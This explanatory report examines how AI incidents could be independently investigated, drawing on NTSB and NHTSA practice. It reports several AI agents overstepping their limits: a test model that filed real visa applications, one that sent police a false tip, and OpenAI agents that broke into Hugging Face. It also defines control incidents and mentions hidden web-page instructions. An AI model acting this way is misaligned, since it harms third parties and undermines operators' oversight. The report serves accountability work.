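# Independent investigation of AI incidents when a few developers supply thousands of deployers

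## Who holds the evidence when an AI system fails

In an independent investigation of an AI incident, a body that did not build, operate or regulate the system finds out why it caused harm, so that others can prevent a repeat. Aviation has long had such bodies. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the aviation regulator, investigates civil air crashes and publishes its findings. AI has no equivalent, and one would be harder to design because an AI system usually reaches the public through several companies, each of which keeps a different part of the record.

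Of those companies, the developer and the deployer matter most. A developer trains a model and controls its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and examine its workings. A deployer uses a developer's model in its own product or operations, and may be a bank, a software company or a city government. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

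### What counts as an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD's full list of harms: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

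In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a further category, the control incident. Their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser, a code environment or an account. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or the human oversight its operator set. The definition applies even if no one outside the company is harmed, but it excludes cases in which an attacker steered the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that it read.

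The two definitions can classify the same event differently. Anthropic, a leading developer, disclosed in October 2026 that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when it should have filled in a practice form. This appears to be a control incident under the definition in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). But the department processed none of the applications and said the model never compromised its systems, so it is doubtful that anyone was harmed in the OECD's sense. An investigator with a mandate limited to harmful events might have been unable to take the case.

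### One request, from the user to the model and back

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the running example of a regulated financial advisory firm that offers its clients an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers a transaction that nobody authorised.

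A client who types a question into a firm's app keeps very little evidence: the reply on the screen, perhaps a screenshot, and knowledge of which accounts and permissions the AI assistant had. The client can do little more than withdraw those permissions or stop using the product.

Inside the app, the question goes to the scaffolding, the software around a model that builds its prompts, connects its tools and checks its outputs. The scaffolding combines the question with a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), the client's history, and passages from a store of documents the firm maintains for the assistant. The firm can log and change all of this, including the list of tools and the checks that run before the assistant can make a payment, but it normally cannot look inside the model.

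The assembled prompt then travels to the servers where the model runs, which may belong to the developer or to a cloud company that resells access. Whoever operates them can record when the request arrived, which customer sent it, and which version of the model handled it. The operator can also reroute traffic or move customers to a newer version. Some of the evidence closest to the event exists only on these servers, and only briefly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the intermediate results in the chips' memory and the exact text given to the model, which operators seldom store.

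The model's output may be an answer for the client or a call to a tool, such as an instruction to transfer money. Many models write out reasoning before producing either. The developer can log the prompt, the reasoning and the output. Unless it has released the weights, only the developer can examine, retrain or withdraw the model. It also holds the training data and the history of changes between versions. The scaffolding then checks the output and carries out any tool call, and the bank that receives a transfer instruction makes its own record. An agent can repeat these steps many times before the client sees a reply.

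Logs record the prompts a system received, the outputs it produced and the tool calls it made. A transcript is the full log of one agent run, including the model's written reasoning if it was kept. Investigators value that reasoning because it can show a plan forming before the agent acts, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the output.

How long the logs survive depends on contracts and company policy. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. Hoefer recounts another episode, in which an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and the company noticed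 in late September. If the same delay had occurred at a customer on the default 30-day terms, the developer's copy of the logs could have expired before anyone thought to ask for it.

### Few developers, many deployers

Six AI firms signed a White House safety accord in September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This number roughly indicates how few companies build frontier models, though one signatory, Nvidia, is a chipmaker.

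Deployers far outnumber developers. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, citing a federal working paper, puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. Larger firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau paper, found that 18% of firms used it in some business function around the turn of the year, but 32% when firms were weighted by employment. The country has more than five million businesses with employees, so even 17% of them would be close to a million organisations.

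That figure needs careful interpretation because the Census question has covered AI in any business function since November 2025, whereas it previously asked only about producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). A company whose marketing staff draft emails with a chatbot therefore counts alongside one that lets an agent move clients' money, though the second is more likely to cause a serious incident. Still, agents are not rare. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments.

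When a few developers supply thousands of deployers, a fault in one model can surface at many deployers at once. The complaints are scattered and look unrelated until someone compares them, and often only the developer is in a position to do that. Models with freely downloadable weights, which Matias and Zhang think reporting rules neglect, pose a different problem for investigators. Anyone can examine such a model, but when a deployer runs it on its own machines, the developer has no logs of the event and only the deployer knows what the model did.

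### What different investigators can see

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by what the investigator can access. Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. Grey-box access adds the deployment's logs, traces, prompts, document store and tool calls. White-box access extends to the weights and training data.

In the case of the financial firm, the deployer has grey-box access. It can find a corrupted document in its store or a gap in its payment checks, but it cannot tell whether the trouble began with tampered training data. The developer has white-box access and can test for that. An outside regulator or response team starts with black-box access and has to infer the cause by probing the system or building a substitute model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect such findings to carry the least confidence and to be the hardest to defend in court.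 The outside investigator has no stake in the answer but starts with the weakest evidence, because the deployer and the developer, who might be at fault, hold the rest.

The same paper acknowledges that real cases are messier, since an investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt. A developer can also update a model without announcing it, and an outside investigator's tests on the current version may then prove little about last month's. There is no standard way yet to establish which version ran or for a developer to hand over evidence. Even the right version can produce different outputs when given the same prompt again.

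Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an inquiry needs them. They also recommend that companies keep change logs for each model version and set up secure programmes in which investigators can examine a model on the company's premises or through a special interface. However, these are only recommendations, and a company under suspicion may see little reason to follow them.

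### Kinds of inquiry

Whether anyone can demand the evidence depends on the kind of inquiry. A safety investigation looks for causes to prevent a repeat, and leaves blame and liability to others. It mainly produces safety recommendations, which are formal requests for a named body to make a change, and which that body may decline.

| Inquiry | Who starts it | What it can compel | What the findings are for |
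|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | A public body with a mandate to find causes | Whatever its statute allows; the NTSB has subpoena power, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records | Preventing a repeat |
| Regulator's enforcement | A regulator that suspects a breach of its rules | Documents and testimony within its legal remit | Penalties and orders |
| Criminal inquiry | Police or prosecutors | Evidence and testimony, through warrants and subpoenas | Deciding whether to prosecute, and proving guilt |
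| Lawsuit | An injured party or a state attorney general | Relevant evidence, under a court's supervision | Damages or a court order |
| Audit | The company, a customer or a legal requirement | What the contract or law provides | Checking a system or firm against a standard, often before anything goes wrong |
| Company's own review | The company | Its own staff and systems, but nobody else's | Repairs, and whatever account it chooses to publish |

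One incident can prompt several inquiries. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, and several attorneys general expressed interest. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) also examined the incident, with OpenAI's consent.

The inquiries also interfere with each other. A safety investigator most wants a frank account of what failed and what engineers knew, but Hoefer points out that this account could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has reason to write less down. This is the main argument for separating safety investigation from the assignment of blame. However, people who were harmed may want the same facts in court, and a rule that shields the investigator's file could keep some of those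 facts from them.

### The gap in the United States

After the Hugging Face breach, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the breach's technical facts and OpenAI's conduct (quoted in Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*). As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach had done so at OpenAI's discretion. Some agencies have powers over AI in a single kind of product, such as cars, but at the end of November 2026 none had both the mandate and expertise to investigate such incidents in general-purpose models.

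As of September, Congress had passed no law on what an AI incident is, how firms should report one or who should investigate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told developers to report incidents promptly and put a Pentagon official in charge of building a reporting system, but its first formal meeting did not take up new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a weak source because it is a software vendor's news page, reports that by mid-November the task force had advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage them to report incidents. That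 might produce more reports, but it gives nobody the power to check them.

The expertise would most likely sit at NIST's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which helped write the October guidance. That guidance is voluntary and asks companies to preserve evidence, analyse causes and notify the government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which puts the centre's independence in question. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to clarify. As of 30 November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). The European Union has a similar gap. It makes developers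 of the most powerful models report serious incidents, but its rules do not require an independent external investigation, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### Caseload, access and the route to a rule

A statute could create the missing mandate. Whether the resulting body would do much good depends on three further questions, which apply equally to existing investigators in other fields.

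With perhaps a million organisations using AI in the United States alone, an independent investigator with a small staff could examine only a tiny share of failures and would need some way of choosing them. Whether it could get and use the logs and the model depends on its legal powers, on whether the evidence still exists when the investigators arrive, and on whether they can make sense of it. If it can only recommend rule changes, it relies on somebody else to act. Even the NTSB meets refusals. After a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, it judged 11 of the aviation regulator's 33 responses to its recommendations "unacceptable", as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*.

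## The US National Transportation Safety Board: how the model works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose answers the NTSB judged unacceptable, writes the rules for American aviation, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. The NTSB does none of this, and it has no authority to regulate or start enforcement action, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

### Separation from the regulator

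Federal investigation of air crashes began in 1926 inside the Commerce Department. Congress moved the work to a bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940, and in 1967 it created the NTSB within the new Department of Transportation. The department also housed the FAA, an agency the investigators might have to criticise. In 1974 Congress took the NTSB out of the department, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" of every other agency, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

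The NTSB is independent of the FAA but not of politics. The president nominates its five board members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them; one seat was vacant at the time of the annual report. Congress also sets the agency's budget. In major cases, the members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations, and they can change their staff's draft, according to the NTSB's (2024) guidance on what follows an accident.

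### Notice, evidence and legal powers

US federal regulations require an aircraft operator to notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and file a written report within 10 days (eCFR, *Reports and statements to be filed*). In practice, the NTSB usually first learns of an accident from the media or the FAA, according to a 2019 NTSB slide presentation. An AI incident may be easier to overlook than a plane crash, as Anthropic's late discovery of the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed.

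The operator must also preserve the wreckage, cargo and all records of the aircraft's operation and maintenance, including the contents of its recorders. Under the eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, this duty lasts until the NTSB takes custody of the material or releases it. The duty begins with the accident and does not depend on a request from the NTSB. Anyone who has to move wreckage should first sketch or photograph its original position if possible. The operator must also keep its internal documents and memoranda about the accident, so it cannot lawfully discard them before investigators arrive.

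The NTSB sends a "Go Team" to major accidents. Its specialists take turns being on call around the clock, ready to leave within a few hours. An investigator-in-charge leads the team, and each specialist handles one part of the inquiry, such as the engines, air traffic control or the weather. The structures specialist, for example, documents the wreckage and calculates impact angles to reconstruct the aircraft's final course. The human performance specialist examines the crew's fatigue, medication, training and workload.

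Separate teams at the Washington headquarters work on the flight recorders. An airliner carries two recorders in crash-resistant housings. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech and other sounds. In 2025 the NTSB completed 529 readouts of recorders and other electronic devices, and its materials laboratory finished 210 examination reports. Recordings can be lost. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The cockpit audio was not preserved, and the board listed its loss among the safety issues in the case.

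Title 49 of the US Code gives the NTSB powers it can use when people don't cooperate. The board can hold hearings, take testimony under oath, and subpoena witnesses and documents, though it has to ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena that someone defies. Its investigators can enter property where an accident happened or where wreckage lies, inspect related records and facilities during reasonable hours, and test the aircraft, its engines and its parts. The NTSB does not investigate crimes. If a crash turns out to be a criminal act, local police or the FBI take the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

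### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees, too few to include an expert on every engine and cockpit display, so it borrows experts from the organisations involved in the accident, which it designates as parties to the investigation. After an airline crash, the parties usually include the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers, and the pilots' and flight attendants' unions. The law makes the FAA a party automatically, and the NTSB chooses the others. A major case can involve more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to an archived edition of the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

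Each NTSB specialist heads a working group whose members come from the parties. The engine group, for example, may spend several days at the crash site and then take the engine apart at a manufacturer's or repair firm's workshop. The head of the group writes a factual report, the party members check it for accuracy, and the NTSB places it in a public file called the docket. NTSB staff then analyse the facts and draft the final report without the parties. The parties may submit proposed findings and recommendations, which also go into the docket.

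The party system gives firms that may have caused the accident a place in the inquiry. An engine maker's engineers know better than anyone which test would expose a weakness in the engine, and their employer may face lawsuits over the same crash. They could influence the outcome without lying, by leaving a question unasked or by encouraging the group to spend its time on the pilots' mistakes. Parties also see evidence as it comes in, which could help their employers prepare a defence. Bereaved families might counter that influence, but they cannot be parties because the NTSB admits only organisations with technical expertise.

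The NTSB bases its reply on the rules in its document *The Party System*. Nobody in a legal or litigation role may take part, and everyone a party assigns to the investigation reports to the NTSB. The parties' submissions are public, so outsiders can compare a manufacturer's arguments with the board's conclusions. The parties cannot address the board members during the public meeting where the board deliberates on the report.

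Some of the board's findings support that reply. In the Alaska Airlines case, it attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also named the FAA's ineffective enforcement as a contributing cause, although the FAA is a party to every aviation investigation. Firms and regulators that controlled the findings would not have allowed that. But the evidence in that case was four missing bolts, which were hard to dispute. The rules protect the analysis better than the collection of facts, and they help little if only a company's engineers know an important fact and it never reaches the working group. An AI board would probably have this problem more often, because it would have less physical evidence for checking what a developer's staff told it.

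### Probable cause, recommendations and lawsuits

The NTSB tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months. Its final report gives the probable cause, often with contributing factors, and may include recommendations to regulators, manufacturers, operators or state governments. If a hazard could soon cause more deaths, the board can issue urgent recommendations before it has determined the cause. Companies and agencies also make changes during an investigation without a formal recommendation, and the NTSB counted 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025.

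Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars any use of a board report in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. The board can therefore name a cause without deciding who pays, and a company has less reason to dispute the details of the report.

The bar still leaves the facts available to the people who were harmed. The eCFR's *Definitions* distinguishes the board's accident report, which contains its determination of the cause, from the investigators' factual reports, which litigants can use. Lawyers still argue over the boundary. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, one side contended that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible, but the federal court struck out the board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. An injured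 person can build a case on the facts in the docket but has to prove the cause independently. A similar division could ease the conflict between candour and victims' access to evidence in AI investigations.

### Staff, budget and the sorting of cases

The NTSB requested $187 million for fiscal 2027, including a one-off $42 million to move its headquarters. The remaining $145 million would pay for 445 full-time-equivalent staff. At the end of September 2025 the agency had 416 employees, down from 445 in fiscal 2024, because people had retired or left during a federal hiring freeze, and it expected to lose more. It takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and assists with about 450 foreign ones. The NTSB also told Congress that automation and AI in vehicles had made investigations harder and that its staff needed training to keep up.

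The agency manages its caseload by spending very little time on most cases. It has to investigate every civil aviation accident, even one in which a light aircraft runs off a grass strip and is substantially damaged. Its mandate is narrower in other kinds of transport. It investigates passenger train accidents, but freight train accidents only if someone dies or the damage is significant. It also investigates major marine casualties and serious pipeline accidents. Road crashes kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and the agency chooses a few to investigate. It has used that freedom to examine automated cars.

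The NTSB's figures for 2025 show how differently the two approaches work:

| | Civil aviation | All other work |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents it takes | Every one | Selected, or above a threshold of severity |
| Reports completed | 1,357 | 79 |
| Reports that board members adopted | 7 | 11 |
| New recommendations | 39 | 92 |

Senior staff approved the other 1,418 reports under authority the board had delegated to them. Only six of the aviation reports led to new recommendations. The agency sent investigators to 242 domestic accidents, fewer than a fifth of its annual intake, so most cases get nothing like a Go Team. It assigns each aviation case a class that determines the depth of the investigation and the kind of report. Virtually all accidents in agricultural flying, such as crop dusting, fall into Class 3 or 4, according to *NTSB Investigation Process*, a trade association's guide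 for agricultural pilots.

Congress asked the NTSB to keep the official census of aviation accidents, which helps justify investigating every one, even if the resulting recommendations alone might not. An analyst can use a complete record to find a fault that recurs across small crashes, none of which would have justified a major inquiry on its own. An AI board would also have to choose between investigating every incident and investigating only some while getting that information from somebody else.

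### The collision near Washington

The system's largest recent test began on the evening of 29 January 2025, when an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. Both aircraft fell into the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

Within six weeks the investigators had found that helicopters on a designated route passed too close to planes landing on one of the airport's runways or taking off in the opposite direction. Rather than wait for its final report, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA in March 2025, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. That summer the board held a 33-hour hearing over three days. It completed the investigation in early 2026, about a year after the crash, with 74 findings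 and 50 recommendations. It faulted the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*.

The most contested recommendation concerns Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B). ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, altitude and speed every second. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts, shows pilots the traffic around them and can sound an alert. Civil aircraft in busy airspace must already transmit, but they need not carry a receiver. The NTSB has recommended compulsory receivers since 2008, as CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* notes, but the FAA has never adopted the idea. *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* (Ryan, 2026) cites the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that simulations of the collision indicated ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's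 crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. It adds that the FAA had not indicated whether it would pursue a rule.

The military was another obstacle. A 2018 agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon exempted certain military aircraft from transmitting, because anyone with a flight-tracking app can read the unencrypted signal, and Congress then wrote the exemption into law. The Black Hawk was not transmitting. The Army's investigation attributed this partly to an equipment failure, though the crew also had permission to fly without the signal, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

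The FAA would not commit itself, so the dispute moved to Congress. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require the receivers and allow exemptions from transmitting only for sensitive government missions. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 in favour, but the bill failed because the fast-track procedure required two-thirds; it would have passed if one member had switched from no to yes. The House passed a competing bill, the ALERT Act, which leaves the standards to the FAA and gives military aircraft more exemptions. In July Homendy urged Congress to end the months-long standoff (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

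The Army published its investigation in October, five months after completing it, and only after the victims' families had obtained and distributed a copy. The lead investigator recommended that Army aircraft carry receivers over heavily built-up areas and transmit in the busiest airspace. The recommendation did not go as far as the Senate bill, but it weakened the case against the bill because it came from inside the service that had been flying under the exemption. The Army also checked the transmitter settings on all 3,585 of its helicopters.

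On 17 November, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement to require receivers on airliners and other civilian aircraft. Negotiators had yet to settle the military provisions (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). Cruz expected the bill to pass by the end of the year. Two days later Senator Jerry Moran, who chairs the aviation subcommittee, said he would not be surprised if it slipped into 2027 (Daleo, 2026, *Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*). A new Congress would have to start over. According to an automated summary above Daleo's article, 47 of 50 recommendations are still open.

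That count understates the response. The FAA has restricted helicopter traffic near the airport and has stopped controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid each other. By September it had also reviewed helicopter routes in four cities and begun reviews in six more. The FAA could make these changes on its own authority, and they needed no new equipment on aircraft. Requiring receivers would impose costs on aircraft owners across the country and raise the question of military secrecy. The NTSB has recommended that requirement for 18 years, but it has still not been adopted.

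The board can still apply public pressure. In late November the Army briefed Homendy and her investigators on a plan to resume helicopter flights to the Pentagon through airspace near the airport. She objected in a statement (reposted by the Washington blogger Prince Of Petworth, 2026, in *NTSB on proposed resumption of military helicopter training flights near DCA*). A week later the Army dropped its plan to resume training flights in December (Shepardson, 2026, *Army agrees to delay resumption of Washington-area helicopter flights*). Her objection probably helped, although the NTSB had no power to ground the helicopters.

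### Wreckage, recorders and certified designs

An AI board would find it harder to get the kind of evidence available to NTSB investigators than to copy the NTSB's statute, party rules and classes of investigation.

Wreckage carries physical traces of what happened, and a laboratory can examine a broken part without relying on the manufacturer's account. Investigators can also often check one organisation's records against another's. For example, the Black Hawk was not broadcasting its position, but the NTSB could plot its track from radar data. After an AI failure, almost all the evidence consists of records that the companies involved can delete or overwrite, and the only outside check may be the records of a bank or website that the agent contacted.

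AI investigators have one advantage over those who investigate fatal flights, which can't be repeated. A developer that has kept the right version of a model can run it thousands of times under the same conditions. These runs could show how often the model fails in that way, even if none reproduces the original output exactly.

Flight recorders help investigators because regulators decided in advance which aircraft must carry them and what they must record, so NTSB staff know what data to expect and have the equipment to read it. A common standard for AI logs would need to cover both developers and deployers. It would also raise a harder privacy problem than aviation has had to solve, because a cockpit recorder captures a few professionals at work, while an AI assistant's logs may contain the medical or financial worries of millions of customers.

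Certification gives investigators a description of how an aircraft should have been built. The FAA approves a design before airlines can use it, and each aircraft that leaves the factory has to match that design. In the Alaska Airlines case, investigators knew that four bolts should have held the panel in place, so their absence explained why it came off. Nobody has an equivalent description of a frontier model, because its weights come out of training and no document specifies what each one should do. An investigator could establish that a model behaved dangerously and still find no part that departed from its design.

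## Automated cars: public investigators already at work on AI systems

Two federal agencies, the NTSB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), already investigate self-driving cars, whose software, like a frontier model, comes partly from training. NHTSA is part of the Department of Transportation and regulates vehicle safety.

### A regulator and an investigator

When crash reports or complaints suggest a defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis. It can eventually order a recall, although manufacturers usually announce one first. After a recall, it can open a recall query to check whether the repair worked. The NTSB can only make recommendations to NHTSA, as it does to the FAA.

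The NTSB investigates few crashes of automated cars. By April 2026 it had completed two investigations of automated driving systems and had two more open, according to its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. It also investigates crashes of cars that only assist a driver, and these investigations can be slow. In March 2026 it met to consider its final report on two fatal crashes of Fords in hands-free mode, the first of which happened in February 2024. NHTSA studies individual crashes more often. Over the past decade it has opened 46 "special crash" investigations of Teslas with self-driving or driver-assistance technology, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026).

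### Reports within five days

NHTSA used to learn of such crashes late, and some manufacturers told it more than others. In 2021 it issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies, currently 106, to report crashes. A company must report once it hears of a qualifying crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A crash qualifies only if the system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

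The duties depend on the level of automation. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to stay attentive. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. The table combines the rules in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) with the estimates in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

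| | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Report due within five days | Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | The same, plus any crash after which a vehicle needs towing |
| Report due by the 15th of the next month | None | Most lesser crashes with property damage |
| Crash reports expected each year | 3,704 | 5,425 |

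Together these come to about 25 crash reports a day, not counting updates. NHTSA can handle that many because each report is short. It expects a company to spend about two hours on each one, and it uses the reports to decide which crashes to examine more closely.

The current version of the order took effect in June 2025. It removed a one-day deadline for the worst crashes and set a $1,000 damage threshold for some minor crashes. It also ended most duplicate reports and the monthly filings from companies that had nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the paperwork, down from 31,319. The law firm Sidley judged in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the changes eased some duties significantly but kept the order's basic structure. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

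The reports are a poor guide to which cars are safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them. A manufacturer without that data may never learn that a customer's car crashed with driver assistance on. Companies don't have to report miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies can also claim confidentiality for the three items an outside researcher would probably want most: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

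In 2026, several commenters asked NHTSA to require reports of near misses and to have someone verify reports. NHTSA declined because near-miss reports would mean extra work for companies and verification would delay reports. It relies instead on follow-up investigations and on fines for late, incomplete or untruthful reports. The fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

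### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel.

Uber held most of the evidence, including video of the driver and the system's record of what its sensors had detected. The NTSB obtained the data and reconstructed the last few seconds. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The system classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. To prevent false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency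 action, which used up nearly all the remaining time.

The log recorded what the software did, but not why Uber had built it that way, so investigators relied partly on the company for the reasons. Their preliminary report cites Uber as saying that it had switched off emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to avoid erratic driving. Other evidence came from outside the company. Police used a warrant to obtain records from the streaming service Hulu, which showed a television programme streaming to the driver's phone.

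In November 2019 the NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its inadequate driver supervision and weak state oversight as contributing factors. By then Uber had removed the one-second delay and left the Volvo's own emergency braking active during automated driving. The board also recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated cars on public roads, but NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators concerned only with blame might have paid little attention to the delay.

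### What Cruise left out

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had the car's video and knew about the dragging by the next morning. Its staff did not mention the dragging when they met regulators that day, and its first reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also omitted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop, and that it learned of the rest from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that connection problems had interrupted some of the video showings.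 The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, about 1% of today's maximum, and to report more about its operations for at least two years. Two months later it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

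The suspension probably hurt Cruise more than the fines did. The reporting order did not get the full facts to investigators at the start, but it mattered because it produced a written federal record that prosecutors could compare with the video. A company that holds the only complete recording can shape the first account of an incident, and an AI developer could do the same with a transcript that no outsider has seen. The NTSB's list of automated-driving investigations does not include the Cruise crash.

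### Tesla and the fatal crash in Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a Level 2 driver-assistance system despite its name. Within days Tesla's self-driving chief said the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*.

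Both agencies opened investigations. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from July, supports Tesla's account. Data recovered from the car showed that the driver engaged the feature, then pressed the accelerator to 100%. Security camera footage showed the car going straight through a junction where it had to turn right.

US regulations help investigators read a car's data. They specify what a crash recorder must store in any car that has one, including speed and accelerator position, and require manufacturers to make a tool for reading it available. Investigators can also compare the data with the wreck. After a fatal Tesla crash and fire in Spring, Texas, in 2021, police suggested that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) examined the damaged steering wheel and the recorder data and found that the seat had been occupied.

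Tesla is a party to the Katy investigation. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to another investigation because the company had released information before the board had checked it. In the Katy case, the recovered data matched what Tesla had said, but the board has not yet determined the cause of the crash. The board is also examining how the automated system performed, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*.

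The Katy investigation has not led to a change in Tesla's software, but Condon notes that a separate NHTSA inquiry could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas. That inquiry began after crashes in which the self-driving feature failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis in 2026.

### Waymo and the school buses

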